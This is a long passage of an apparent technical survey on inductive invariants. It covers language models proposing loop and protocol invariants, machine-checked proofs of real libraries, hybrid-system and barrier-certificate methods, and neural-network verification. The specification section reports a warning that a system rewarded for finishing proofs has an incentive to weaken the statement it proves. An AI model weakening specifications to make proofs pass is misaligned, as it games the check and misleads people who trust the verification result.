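Code2Inv is a set of 133 short C programs, each with a loop and a claim to prove. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran three of OpenAI's reasoning models on it, using the solver Z3 as the checker and allowing up to five proposals per program. They report that all three models solved all 133 programs. The model o1 needed one proposal per program, while the smaller o3-mini solved 95 on the first proposal and the rest within four. For comparison, they list 68 programs solved by the k-induction tool ESBMC, 92 by a neural network trained for the task, and 103 with GPT-3.5 and 107 with GPT-4 by LEMUR, an earlier propose-and-check tool.

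This result is probably wrong. *CLN2Inv* (Ryan, Yao and colleagues, 2020) had already solved 124 of the programs with a learned method and counted the other nine as theoretically unsolvable. If those nine are unsolvable, a sound checker should have rejected every candidate invariant for them.

The checking script that Bharti and colleagues print would accept every candidate. It asserts the negations of all three conditions together and asks Z3 once whether any values satisfy them. The negated start condition requires the candidate to be false in some state, and the negated step condition requires it to be true in that same state. Z3 would therefore always answer "unsatisfiable", which the tool treats as success. The tool can't have used exactly this script, because it did reject some proposals. Still, the method's soundness depends on the script that queries the solver being correct, even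 though it doesn't depend on the model being correct.

Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, found much lower success rates with older models. They sampled 210 problems from a set where every problem was known to have a valid invariant, and gave a model up to 50 attempts at each. GPT-4o solved 40% with a plain request and 49% with instructions about what an invariant must do. The best result was 76% with solved examples in the prompt, and 78% with both examples and instructions.

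They also asked for formulas that had to meet only one condition at a time. GPT-4o's success rate was 45% for the start condition, 40% for the safety condition and 15% for the step condition. The 15% is striking because the formula "true" always meets the step condition.

The models were worse at repairing invariants than at generating them. Given failed invariants and the reasons they failed, the models fixed at most 16% of them, even when the feedback included the exact values that broke the condition. One reason, suggested by the LORIS example, is that such values show that a candidate is wrong but not which step of the model's reasoning was wrong.

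With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs, or about 97%. Li and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 93.1%, which is presumably lower because it averages over repeated runs. LORIS also solved 47 of 50 further programs with non-linear properties, such as those involving products of variables.

### Protocols

Loops like these need a few short facts, but a protocol may need a dozen, all correct at once. Cao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on two-phase commit, in which machines vote on whether to carry out a transaction and a coordinator announces the outcome. They asked the model for a complete invariant and returned a counterexample after each failure. It made 44 attempts before time ran out, and none passed.

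Each attempt contained between 13 and 26 clauses, many of them correct. The model repeatedly included a clause requiring that if the coordinator has sent an abort signal, at least one machine has not voted yes. This is false, because a machine can vote yes and then crash, which also leads to an abort. One such clause makes the whole conjunction incorrect, and the counterexample does not identify the clause, so the model alternated between similar candidates.

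The tool IC3Syn uses ordinary software to run the IC3 algorithm, which strengthens a proof one fact at a time, and calls the language model only to propose facts that might exclude particular bad states. In the first such state, one machine has an abort signal, but the flag that records a "no" vote or a crash is not set. If the machine acts on the signal, it aborts without the flag set, which the safety property forbids. The model proposed 15 facts that might exclude this state. The software chose the fact that the signal has gone either to no machine or to every machine, and checked it before adding it to the proof. The full run took 171 seconds. It needed two model calls, because facts already learned excluded most of the later bad states. The final proof used eight facts in addition to the safety property.

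IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the comparison, including several that none of the four earlier tools solved, such as MongoLoglessDynamicRaft. If the model never produces a usable fact, the software excludes exactly the bad states it has found so far, so the search still finishes on a fixed number of machines. An invariant that is inductive for three machines may not be inductive for four, so the team then proved each of the 29 for any number of machines in TLAPS, a proof system for protocols written in TLA+.

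### Why small problems say little about large ones

A benchmark loop fits on one page, and the prompt includes the property to prove. In a large program, the relevant facts concern data structures that many functions share, and often nobody has written down the property. The Code2Inv benchmark has been public since 2018, so models may have seen its programs and published solutions in training.

A study from December 2026 gives some evidence on both points. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts between software and the implicit rules that govern how it should work, and calls these rules invariants. They are closer to safety properties than to the extra facts that make a property inductive. The researchers chose 21 known bugs in four open-source projects and gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code, three times per bug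 for each method. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions behaved differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives these results:

| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
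| Attempting an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which runs code on unknown values | 0 | 13, of which the execution engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs | 0 | 1 |

When given the rule, the model could find nearly every violation. Working out the rule from the code was much harder, although a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 violations by code review without being given the rule. The proofs were informal and no checker verified them, so they are evidence about a model's ability to reason from invariants but don't guarantee that any code is correct.

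Memory was also a factor. When asked about the same bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards.

Stronger models have also produced longer verified programs. RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to formalise parts of a standard algorithms textbook, which the team abandoned because the models weren't good enough. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents supervised by a researcher produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks.

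### Proofs about real software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that runs a library on generated inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications, so the proofs cover every input up to a certain size rather than only the inputs that were tested.

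EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems showing that, for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The theorems don't establish that the library computes the right answer. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* adds that the programs run in a single thread and include all the libraries they use.

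A decoder may run a loop millions of times on a 64 MB file, so the proof needs a loop invariant, such as the condition that the position in the buffer never passes its end. In a proof assistant, this condition appears as an induction hypothesis, and the checker verifies it with the rest of the proof. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and a typical proof had around 600,000. That is too much for people to read, but they don't need to, because the proof checker Rocq checked the proofs against the specifications.

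Trying to prove that programs could not crash also uncovered real crashes. RBC-Ukraine lists a counter that could drop below zero and cause an out-of-bounds write during decompression, and an image-decoder bug that needed an input of almost 64 MB and over 2 GB of memory to trigger. Claude repaired bugs and then proved the properties of the repaired code.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a second project, which proved more about one piece of software. Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to verify the encryption part of libsignal, the library inside the messaging app Signal. The proof covers the compiled program for Arm processors, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. People set the scope and wrote instructions for the agents, which ran on the model Gemini 4 Carbon. The agents first defined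 in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and system calls work. They then wrote the specification of Signal's cryptography, with about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematical reasoning, and another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled code matches the specification. They flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

This is a stronger property than the absence of crashes, since a program that never crashes can still encrypt messages wrongly. Proofs that code matches a specification generally depend on an invariant that links the two, such as "at this point in the program, these bytes in memory represent that key in the specification". Each block of instructions must preserve the invariant.

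Even so, matching the specification does not show that the specified protocol keeps messages secret. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) study that question in *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*. They analysed the design of the protocol that continually replaces Signal's message keys, including how it handles messages that arrive out of order, and proved that it can recover its security after an attacker steals keys. They have only partial results for more complex variants.

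### When proofs are cheap, the specification is the weak point

If a model writes the specification as well as the proof, a checker will accept a correct proof even if it proves the wrong claim. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, divides this objection into two questions that no proof checker can answer: whether the formal model describes the real program, and whether the theorem states what people want from that program.

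On the first, they cite SysMoBench, a benchmark for formal models of existing systems. Asked to model Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, Claude produced a model very close to the textbook version in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's implementation. Across leading language models, the specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. An invariant may be inductive for such a model without proving anything about the program that runs.

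Their example for the second question is a calculation step that wrongly concludes from 3ˣ = 5 that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, instead of 45. A tool that translates mathematics into Lean made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable, for the same reason that "false" is an invariant of a system with no start states. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a system rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

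True and sensible theorems also leave gaps. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* tested a data-compression program written in Lean, with a proof that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that copied its input without compressing it. An agent running Claude put the program through 105 million fuzzing runs and found no memory errors in the verified application code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, as jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) stresses. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

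*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) documents thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their makers advertise as formally verified. Nine were in parts without proofs, and one of those caused real decryption failures in Signal's newer encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

One reply is that a specification is far shorter than a proof, so people can still check it. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Reviewing a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, but the team still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. For an invariant proof, someone has to read the start states, the steps and the safety property, but not the invariant itself,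 because any invariant that passes the three conditions is good enough.

Others try to translate programs without using a language model. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program into its formal model with a fixed set of rules, because correcting one faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. Where the formal model can run, they also suggest running it and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mistakes with little effort, but it doesn't prove the translation correct. Working on compiled code, as the Signal project did, avoids modeling a programming language and trusting a compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for a proof about an entire Linux program on the x86 processors common in PCs. The proof still relies on its description of the processor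 and the operating system.

The specification can also come from something people already use, as Anthropic and Theorem's did. "This program does not crash on any input under 64 MB" is hard to get subtly wrong, but it is a modest claim. Richer properties are harder to specify. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

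## How does the method work when the system moves continuously?

The step condition relates a state to its successor, but a moving car has no successor state. Its position changes continuously, and there is always another moment between any two. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) describes hybrid systems as those that combine such continuous change with discrete jumps. In a car, the controller instantly sets the acceleration to a new value, and position and speed then follow a differential equation until the controller's next decision. A program that stores real numbers but changes them only in steps is still a discrete system.

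### Jumps and flows

One shortcut is to sample the car's state at fixed intervals and treat the car as a program, but this ignores what happens between samples. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in a tenth of a second. If samples are that far apart, its front bumper can be in front of a 2 m deep obstacle in one sample and past it in the next, so neither sample has the bumper inside the obstacle.

Another option is to solve the differential equation and prove the invariant at every time along the solution. This works for a car with constant acceleration, whose position is a quadratic function of time. But solutions are often much more complicated than the equations they solve (Platzer and Tan, 2019, *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*), and many have no usable formula.

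The usual method avoids solutions and splits the step condition in two. We check a jump exactly like a program step. For a flow, we write the invariant as e ≥ 0, where e is an expression in the state variables, and compute how fast e changes as the state moves. If the differential equation is x′ = f(x), with n variables, that rate is

∂e/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂e/∂xₙ · fₙ(x).

In this section, a prime on a variable means its rate of change over time, no longer its value after a step. Computing the rate of change of e takes only differentiation and substitution. If that rate is at least 0 in every state, e can never fall from a non-negative value to a negative one.

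### A car following another

Suppose a car follows another that holds a constant speed. Let p be the gap between them and v the closing speed, meaning the rear car's speed minus the front car's. If the rear car's acceleration is a, then p′ = −v and v′ = a. The rear car can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and its controller makes a new decision at most T seconds after the last. The property to prove is p > 0.

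Alone, p > 0 fails the step condition for the same reason that y ≥ 1 failed for the two-integer program. A gap of 1 m at a closing speed of 30 m/s satisfies p > 0, but no braking can prevent the crash. The candidate must also relate the gap to the speed.

The invariant is 2Bp > v², which means that the gap p exceeds the braking distance v²/(2B). Under full braking, v′ = −B, so the rate of change of 2Bp − v² is 2B·(−v) − 2v·(−B) = 0. If the invariant holds when braking starts, it therefore holds for as long as braking lasts, and p > v²/(2B) ≥ 0 throughout.

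Accelerating uses up some of that margin, so the controller may do it only when enough will be left. After T seconds of acceleration, the closing speed is v + AT and the gap is p − vT − AT²/2. The invariant must hold for these new values, which gives

p > (v + AT)²/(2B) + vT + AT²/2.

The first term is the braking distance from the higher speed, and the last two are the distance the car closes during the T seconds.

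This condition concerns only the moment T, while the car passes through every moment before it, and the controller may also decide early. Write g(t) for the value of 2Bp − v² after t seconds of acceleration:

g(t) = 2B(p − vt − At²/2) − (v + At)².

The slope of g is −2(A + B)(v + At), which decreases at the constant rate 2A(A + B). The graph of g therefore bends downwards, and its minimum over an interval is at one of the two ends. The invariant makes g positive at t = 0 and the acceleration condition makes it positive at t = T, so g is positive throughout. If the rear car is closing in, g only falls and its minimum is at t = T. If the front car is pulling away, v is negative and g rises first, so the minimum could be at either end.

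A car moving at v = 10 m/s can brake at B = 6 m/s² or accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and it makes a decision every T = 0.1 s. To brake at once, it needs a gap of more than 100/12, or about 8.33 m. To accelerate until the next decision, it needs more than 104.04/12 + 1 + 0.01, or about 9.68 m. If decisions were one second apart, it would need more than 23 m to accelerate.

Now suppose a controller compares the gap only with the current braking distance. At a gap of 9 m it accelerates, because the braking distance is 8.33 m. A tenth of a second later the gap is 7.99 m and the closing speed is 10.2 m/s, so braking takes 8.67 m. The controller then brakes fully, but the cars still collide about 1.2 seconds later, at 2.9 m/s. The gap was positive at every decision before the collision. Platzer's survey illustrates hybrid systems with a similar crash, which no available action could prevent by the time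 the follower braked.

The argument fits the three conditions if one step is a full control cycle, meaning a decision followed by at most T seconds of motion. The start condition is that the car begins with 2Bp > v². The decision changes only the acceleration, which does not appear in the invariant. Braking is always allowed, so the controller always has a safe action. The proof assumes that the front car holds its speed. If that car brakes, v grows in a way the equations leave out.

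Besides algebra, computing which states the system could reach can cover the time between decisions. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one and a simpler baseline that can keep the system safe from any state in a known region. Before each decision period, the software computes a set containing every state the advanced controller could reach within that period. If any state in the set lies outside the region, the baseline controller takes over. The paper reports trials of the design on a water tank pump and on a car that obeys stop signs.

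### Differential dynamic logic

Platzer's differential dynamic logic, or dL, turns such arguments into formal proofs. It describes a hybrid system as a program whose instructions include differential equations. The car's claim looks like this:

2Bp > v² → [ ( (accelerate if the condition holds, or brake); move for at most T seconds )* ] p > 0

The star means that the cycle repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean that what follows is true after every possible run. The proof keeps A, B and T as symbols, so it covers all cars with positive values for them. The prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic.

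Two of the logic's three main principles for flows are the differential invariant and the differential cut. A differential invariant is the rate test described above. A differential cut lets a proof establish one fact about the flow and then assume it while proving the next. For example, a continuous version of the two-integer program is x′ = 1 and y′ = x, with both variables starting at 1. On its own, y ≥ 1 fails the rate test because the rate of y is x, which could be negative. But x ≥ 0 passes because x only grows, and once this is proved, the rate of y is never negative, so y ≥ 1 passes too. The proof strengthens the invariant one piece at a time, as it did for the program.

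Both principles fail to prove some true invariants. Suppose a robot approaches a wall and slows down so that its speed always equals the remaining gap p, which gives p′ = −p. The gap halves about every 0.7 seconds and never reaches zero, so p > 0 is an invariant. But p decreases in every state where p > 0, so the rate test fails.

A differential ghost, a variable added only for the proof, solves this. Here the ghost y follows y′ = y/2. The rate of change of p·y² is −p·y² + p·2y·(y/2) = 0, so p·y² is constant. If y starts at 1/√p, using the initial value of p, then p·y² is always 1, so p must stay positive. Programmers use the same trick when they add a variable that records the original input.

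The ghost's equation must be linear in the ghost. With y′ = y², for example, y can reach infinity in finite time. The enlarged system's solution would end at that moment, so a proof about it would not cover what the robot does afterwards.

Platzer and Tan proved that these three principles suffice for every true invariant that consists of equations joined by "and" and "or". For invariants with inequalities, they add axioms stating that solutions exist and are unique, and an induction principle over real time. Checking whether a condition is an invariant of a differential equation then becomes equivalent to answering a question of arithmetic. If the condition and the equation use only polynomials, an algorithm can always answer that question, so the method can disprove invariants as well as prove them. When sines and cosines appear, the reduction still works, but the arithmetic can be undecidable.

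*Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018), an earlier version of this work, concludes that the search for invariants is the only challenge left. That conclusion applies to a single flow, where finding an invariant is already hard. For hybrid systems in general, Platzer notes that even in very simple classes, no algorithm can confirm safety for every safe system, and none can confirm a violation for every unsafe one.

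### Barrier certificates

Control engineers have a closely related method that lends itself to numerical search. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed proving a hybrid system safe with a single function h of the state, or one function for each mode if the system has several. The conditions are:

1. Start: h(x) ≤ 0 in every start state.
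2. Safety: h(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Flow: h does not increase along the differential equation. If unknown disturbances act on the system, this must hold for every value they can take.
4. Jump: a jump from a state where the old mode's function is at most 0 lands in a state where the new mode's function is at most 0.

The states with h ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant, which control theory calls a forward-invariant set. For the braking car, h = v² − 2Bp works if "unsafe" means p < 0.

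The flow condition can require that h not increase in any state, or only on the boundary, where h = 0. Requiring it in every state is safe but excludes many useful functions. Requiring it only on the boundary seems enough, because a run that starts with h ≤ 0 cannot reach a positive value without passing through 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem uses the boundary condition, requiring that the rate of change of h be at most 0 wherever h = 0.

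As printed, that theorem is false. Let the state be one number x that starts at 0 and grows at rate x′ = 1, and let every state with x ≥ 1 be unsafe. Take h = x². The start condition holds because h(0) = 0, and the safety condition holds because h is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The flow condition holds because the only boundary point is x = 0, where the rate of h is 2x·1 = 0. But x leaves 0 immediately and reaches the unsafe region after one second. The proof relies on the claim that h cannot become positive if its rate is at most 0 on the boundary. That claim fails here because the rate of h is 0 at x = 0 but positive just beyond it.

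There are two easy fixes. The first, which Prajna and Jadbabaie also give, requires the rate to be at most 0 in every state, so the example fails because 2x is positive for x > 0. The second still tests only the boundary but requires the rate there to be strictly below 0, so the example fails at x = 0. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) uses this strict condition in its definition.

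Each repair can succeed where the other fails. The braking car passes the test in every state because its h is constant, and it fails the strict boundary test for the same reason. The opposite happens in Platzer and Tan's running example, a system in the plane whose runs spiral towards the unit circle from both sides. If h = u² + v² − 4, where u and v are the coordinates, then h falls at rate 6 on the circle of radius 2, so the strict boundary test succeeds. The test in every state fails because h rises inside the unit circle, although no run that starts within radius 2 ever leaves that disc.

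Neither test can prove that the robot at the wall is safe, whatever h we choose. Suppose the robot starts at p = 1 and p ≤ 0 is unsafe. Then h must be positive at 0 and at most 0 at 1, so it must slope downwards somewhere in between. The robot moves towards smaller p, so h rises there, and the test in every state fails. The strict boundary test fails at the first zero of h above p = 0, because h cannot slope upwards there and so cannot fall as the robot moves. The strict test does succeed if we allow a little tolerance. If only p ≤ −0.1 is unsafe, then h = −p − 0.05 changes at the rate p, which is −0.05 on the boundary. Barrier certificates therefore suit systems that are safe with some margin, while the ghost argument also covers systems that come arbitrarily close to danger.

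### Searching with sums of squares

To find h automatically, Prajna and Jadbabaie write it as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, like the templates for programs. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be non-negative on some region. Deciding this exactly is hard in general, but a polynomial is non-negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials.

Regions enter through multipliers. To show that q ≥ 0 wherever r ≥ 0, it is enough to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with q = σ₀ + σ₁·r. For example, 1 − x is non-negative wherever 1 − x² is, because

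1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²).

Here σ₀ is ½(1 − x)² and σ₁ is the constant ½. The multiplier plays the same role as λ in Farkas' lemma. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as mᵀWm, where m lists products of the variables and W is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

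The choice between the two flow conditions also affects the search for h. If the rate must be at most 0 in every state, the unknown coefficients of h never multiply other unknowns. The average of two valid certificates is then also valid, so the search is convex and a solver can handle it directly. The boundary version needs a term λ(x)·h(x) in which both factors are unknown, so the search is not convex. Prajna and Jadbabaie start from a certificate found by the convex search, then search iteratively for certificates that only need to satisfy the boundary version.

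For polynomials of fixed degree, the computation needed for the convex search grows polynomially with the number of state variables. The search can still miss certificates, since some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares and the degree may be too low. The solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a result that barely satisfies a condition needs an exact check before it counts as a proof. The thesis *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* extends the approach to systems with random disturbances, where it gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

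### CESAR: computing the conditions for each action

In the car example, a person found the invariant and the condition for accelerating. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates finding both. The user supplies the differential equations, the possible actions and the safety property, and leaves blanks for the invariant and for the condition on each action. *CESAR* fills in the blanks to produce a control envelope, which lists every action proved safe in each state. Engineers can then use any controller, including one too complex to verify, and monitor whether its actions stay within the envelope.

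An invariant that no state satisfies is trivially preserved, so the difficulty is finding one that allows as much as possible. CESAR therefore treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks actions and an opponent picks how long each control cycle lasts, up to T. The ideal invariant is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever. CESAR also requires at least one allowed action in every state of the invariant, since a controller with no allowed action would satisfy the safety claim without controlling anything.

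The game contains a loop of unlimited length, so CESAR first solves an easier version in which the controller must choose one action and keep to it. In one test problem, a train must stop before the end of the track it has permission to use. If the train can only brake, the loop reduces to a single stretch of motion, and solving the equations gives the invariant that the remaining distance must exceed v²/(2B). CESAR then computes when accelerating for up to T seconds preserves that invariant. The resulting condition is the car's formula with the remaining track in place of the gap.

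Sometimes the controller must switch actions to stay safe. In another test problem, a robot moves left or down at speed V through an L-shaped corridor of width 2R. Going down forever is safe only in the vertical part. In the horizontal part, the robot must move left and then switch to going down. It is guaranteed a chance to switch in time only if it travels less than the corridor's width in one control cycle (VT < 2R). CESAR finds this condition when it allows the controller to switch actions once, and finds nothing more when it allows two switches.

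CESAR solved all eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed the answers. Six were optimal, meaning that no other invariant covers more states, although the optimality tests were done by hand. The other two problems have differential equations without solutions in ordinary arithmetic, so CESAR approximated them using automatically generated differential invariants. The main limit is the time needed for the arithmetic, which can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. One problem took 26 seconds with intermediate simplification and more than 20 minutes without it.

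*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to goals such as eventually reaching a target. The method works backwards from the end of the program, attaching to each part a formula that describes the states from which the controller can still win. At loops and some flows, the formula has to be guessed.

### Language models as a source of certificates

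Researchers have used language models to guess formulas for continuous systems that a checker can verify, as they did for programs. Taheri and colleagues collected 100 systems with one to eight variables. In 68 of them, the model had to design a controller along with the barrier certificate. Their software tests each candidate on 5,000 sampled states, sends those that pass to SMT solvers, and gives the model any counterexample found. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems from a single prompt and 90 with the full procedure, which also supplied solutions to similar systems. GPT-4o solved 17 and 46, respectively.

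One of the certificates shows why checking can be so much easier than finding. The system has four variables, with

x₁′ = −x₁ + 4.5, x₂′ = x₁ − x₂ − 3, x₃′ = −0.5x₃, x₄′ = −0.3x₄.

The system comes to rest at (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0). The model's candidate function was the squared distance from that point minus 25, so the invariant is a ball of radius 5. With a = x₁ − 4.5 and b = x₂ − 1.5, the function's rate of change as the system moves is −2a² + 2ab − 2b² − x₃² − 0.6x₄², which is negative everywhere except at the resting point. The unsafe states, where x₁ and x₂ are both at least 9, are well outside the ball.

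The solvers are a weak point when equations contain functions such as cosine. Taheri and colleagues' software sometimes replaces these functions with polynomial approximations, and a proof about the approximation does not automatically hold for the original. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing any statement the solvers cannot settle, unchanged, to the proof language Lean.

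In the paper's worked example, the model proposed the function 1 − x₁² − x₂². The function is positive on the safe side by convention, so it must increase over time on the unit circle. Two solvers did not support the cosine in the equations, a third required bounded variables, and the fourth timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then proved in Lean, on its third attempt, that the function's rate of change on the circle is at least 0.3. The tool verified 81 of 105 systems, about 77%, compared with 60% when the model had only one attempt at a certificate. For 22 of the 81, solvers alone would have left some condition unproved.

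A much smaller model can do part of this work after special training. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 examples. They made each example by first choosing a polynomial h and then constructing a differential equation along which h never increases. They check the model's output using sums of squares. This check is easy because once the model has fixed h, only λ(x) is unknown in the product λ(x)·h(x), so the problem is convex.

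They compared the model with PENBMI, a numerical solver that searches for h and the multipliers together, and with FOSSIL 2.0, which trains a neural network to serve as the certificate. The table gives the share of 1,000 test systems that each method solved.

| State variables | Language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
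| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |
| All | 61.0% | 36.4% | 58.7% |

The language model took 1.8 seconds per system on average, compared with 24.5 for PENBMI and 14.3 for FOSSIL 2.0. It did worse than FOSSIL 2.0 on small systems and better on larger ones. However, the comparison favours the language model because the test systems came from the same backward construction as its training examples. Engineers do not get their equations that way, so a success rate on these systems is weak evidence of how the model would do on a real aircraft or power plant.

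Proofs for full hybrid systems need more than one function. They combine loop invariants, differential cuts and choices of action. Few KeYmaera X proofs exist online for a language model to learn from. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write such proofs. The model analyses the problem and proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails, and the model summarises the lessons from that attempt before trying again.

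They tested this on five problems that they had designed to be difficult, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear plant's cooling system. GPT-5 proved all five, but only two when it received the full list of past attempts instead of the summaries. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none, partly because of how they chose the problems. An expert had taken three days to prove the cooling system safe by hand, while the model's two rounds of attempts took about 47 and 40 minutes and cost $12.70 in total.

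The animal population problem shows what the model had to discover. Prey x and predators y follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy, where a, b, d and g are positive constants. A forest department can add animals of either kind at unpredictable intervals of any length, and must keep both populations above given minimums. The populations generally rise and fall, which makes them hard to bound over the long run. But at x = g/d and y = a/b both rates are zero, so the populations stay constant until the department adds animals.

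The strategy is to add just enough animals to reach that point, which works only if neither population already exceeds it. The loop invariant is therefore that each population lies between its minimum and its equilibrium value. The ordinary flow alone can break this condition, but the department's action followed by the flow preserves it, just as the car's invariant depends on the controller's choice. GPT-5 found the invariant, the number of animals to add and a 49-line proof. The result holds for all values of the constants that meet the assumptions and for unlimited time, whereas the goal in a 2025 competition on similar equations was to cover 3.64 units of time. The theorem shows only that this strategy works, and others may still fail.

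The team also asked the model to find control envelopes, along with some of the starting assumptions. It solved four of the five problems with a budget of $10 per problem, while the 2025 tool solved none without extra heuristics. When the team removed the model's ability to write detailed proofs and to return to an earlier bad guess, it solved two.

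## What becomes harder when a component is learned?

In the car example, a person wrote the rule that decides when the car may accelerate. Now suppose that a trained neural network makes this choice. Zhou and Tripakis define such a system as a transition system consisting of a neural network controller and an environment in a closed loop. The network reads the state, its output acts on the environment, and the resulting state is the network's next input. If π is the network, f is the environment's response and x′ again means the next state, one step is

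x′ = f(x, π(x)).

When a component is learned, the step condition becomes harder to check, an invariant becomes harder to think of, and the safety property is more likely to be false. The start, step and safety conditions stay the same, and so does the proof that they suffice, because it does not depend on what Next contains.

### A step with up to 2ᴺ cases

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result y, often ReLU(y) = max(0, y). A ReLU unit is "on" when y is positive, and outputs y. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula. We could then check a linear claim about it by solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently.

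A network with N ReLU units has 2ᴺ on/off patterns, and each may give a different linear formula. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses robot controllers with two layers of 16 ReLU units, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, patterns. Not every pattern can occur, since ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for example, are never on together.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies whether some input in a given region produces an output in a given region. This problem is in NP because a linear program can check a short list of on/off settings for the ReLUs. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because a network can encode a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause has the value 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if any of the three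 is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of all clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when this sum can equal the number of clauses.

The inputs must be 0 or 1 for this to work, but a network also accepts fractions. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues attached a small sub-network to each input to rule fractions out, but that sub-network let through everything between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

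ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single layer, and becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. The result also assumes exact arithmetic, but deployed networks often store their numbers in a few bits. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that verifying these *quantized* networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is about bits. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

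### How a network verifier works

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It either proves the claim for the whole region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Many verifiers compute bounds on the output, then split the region if the bounds are too loose.

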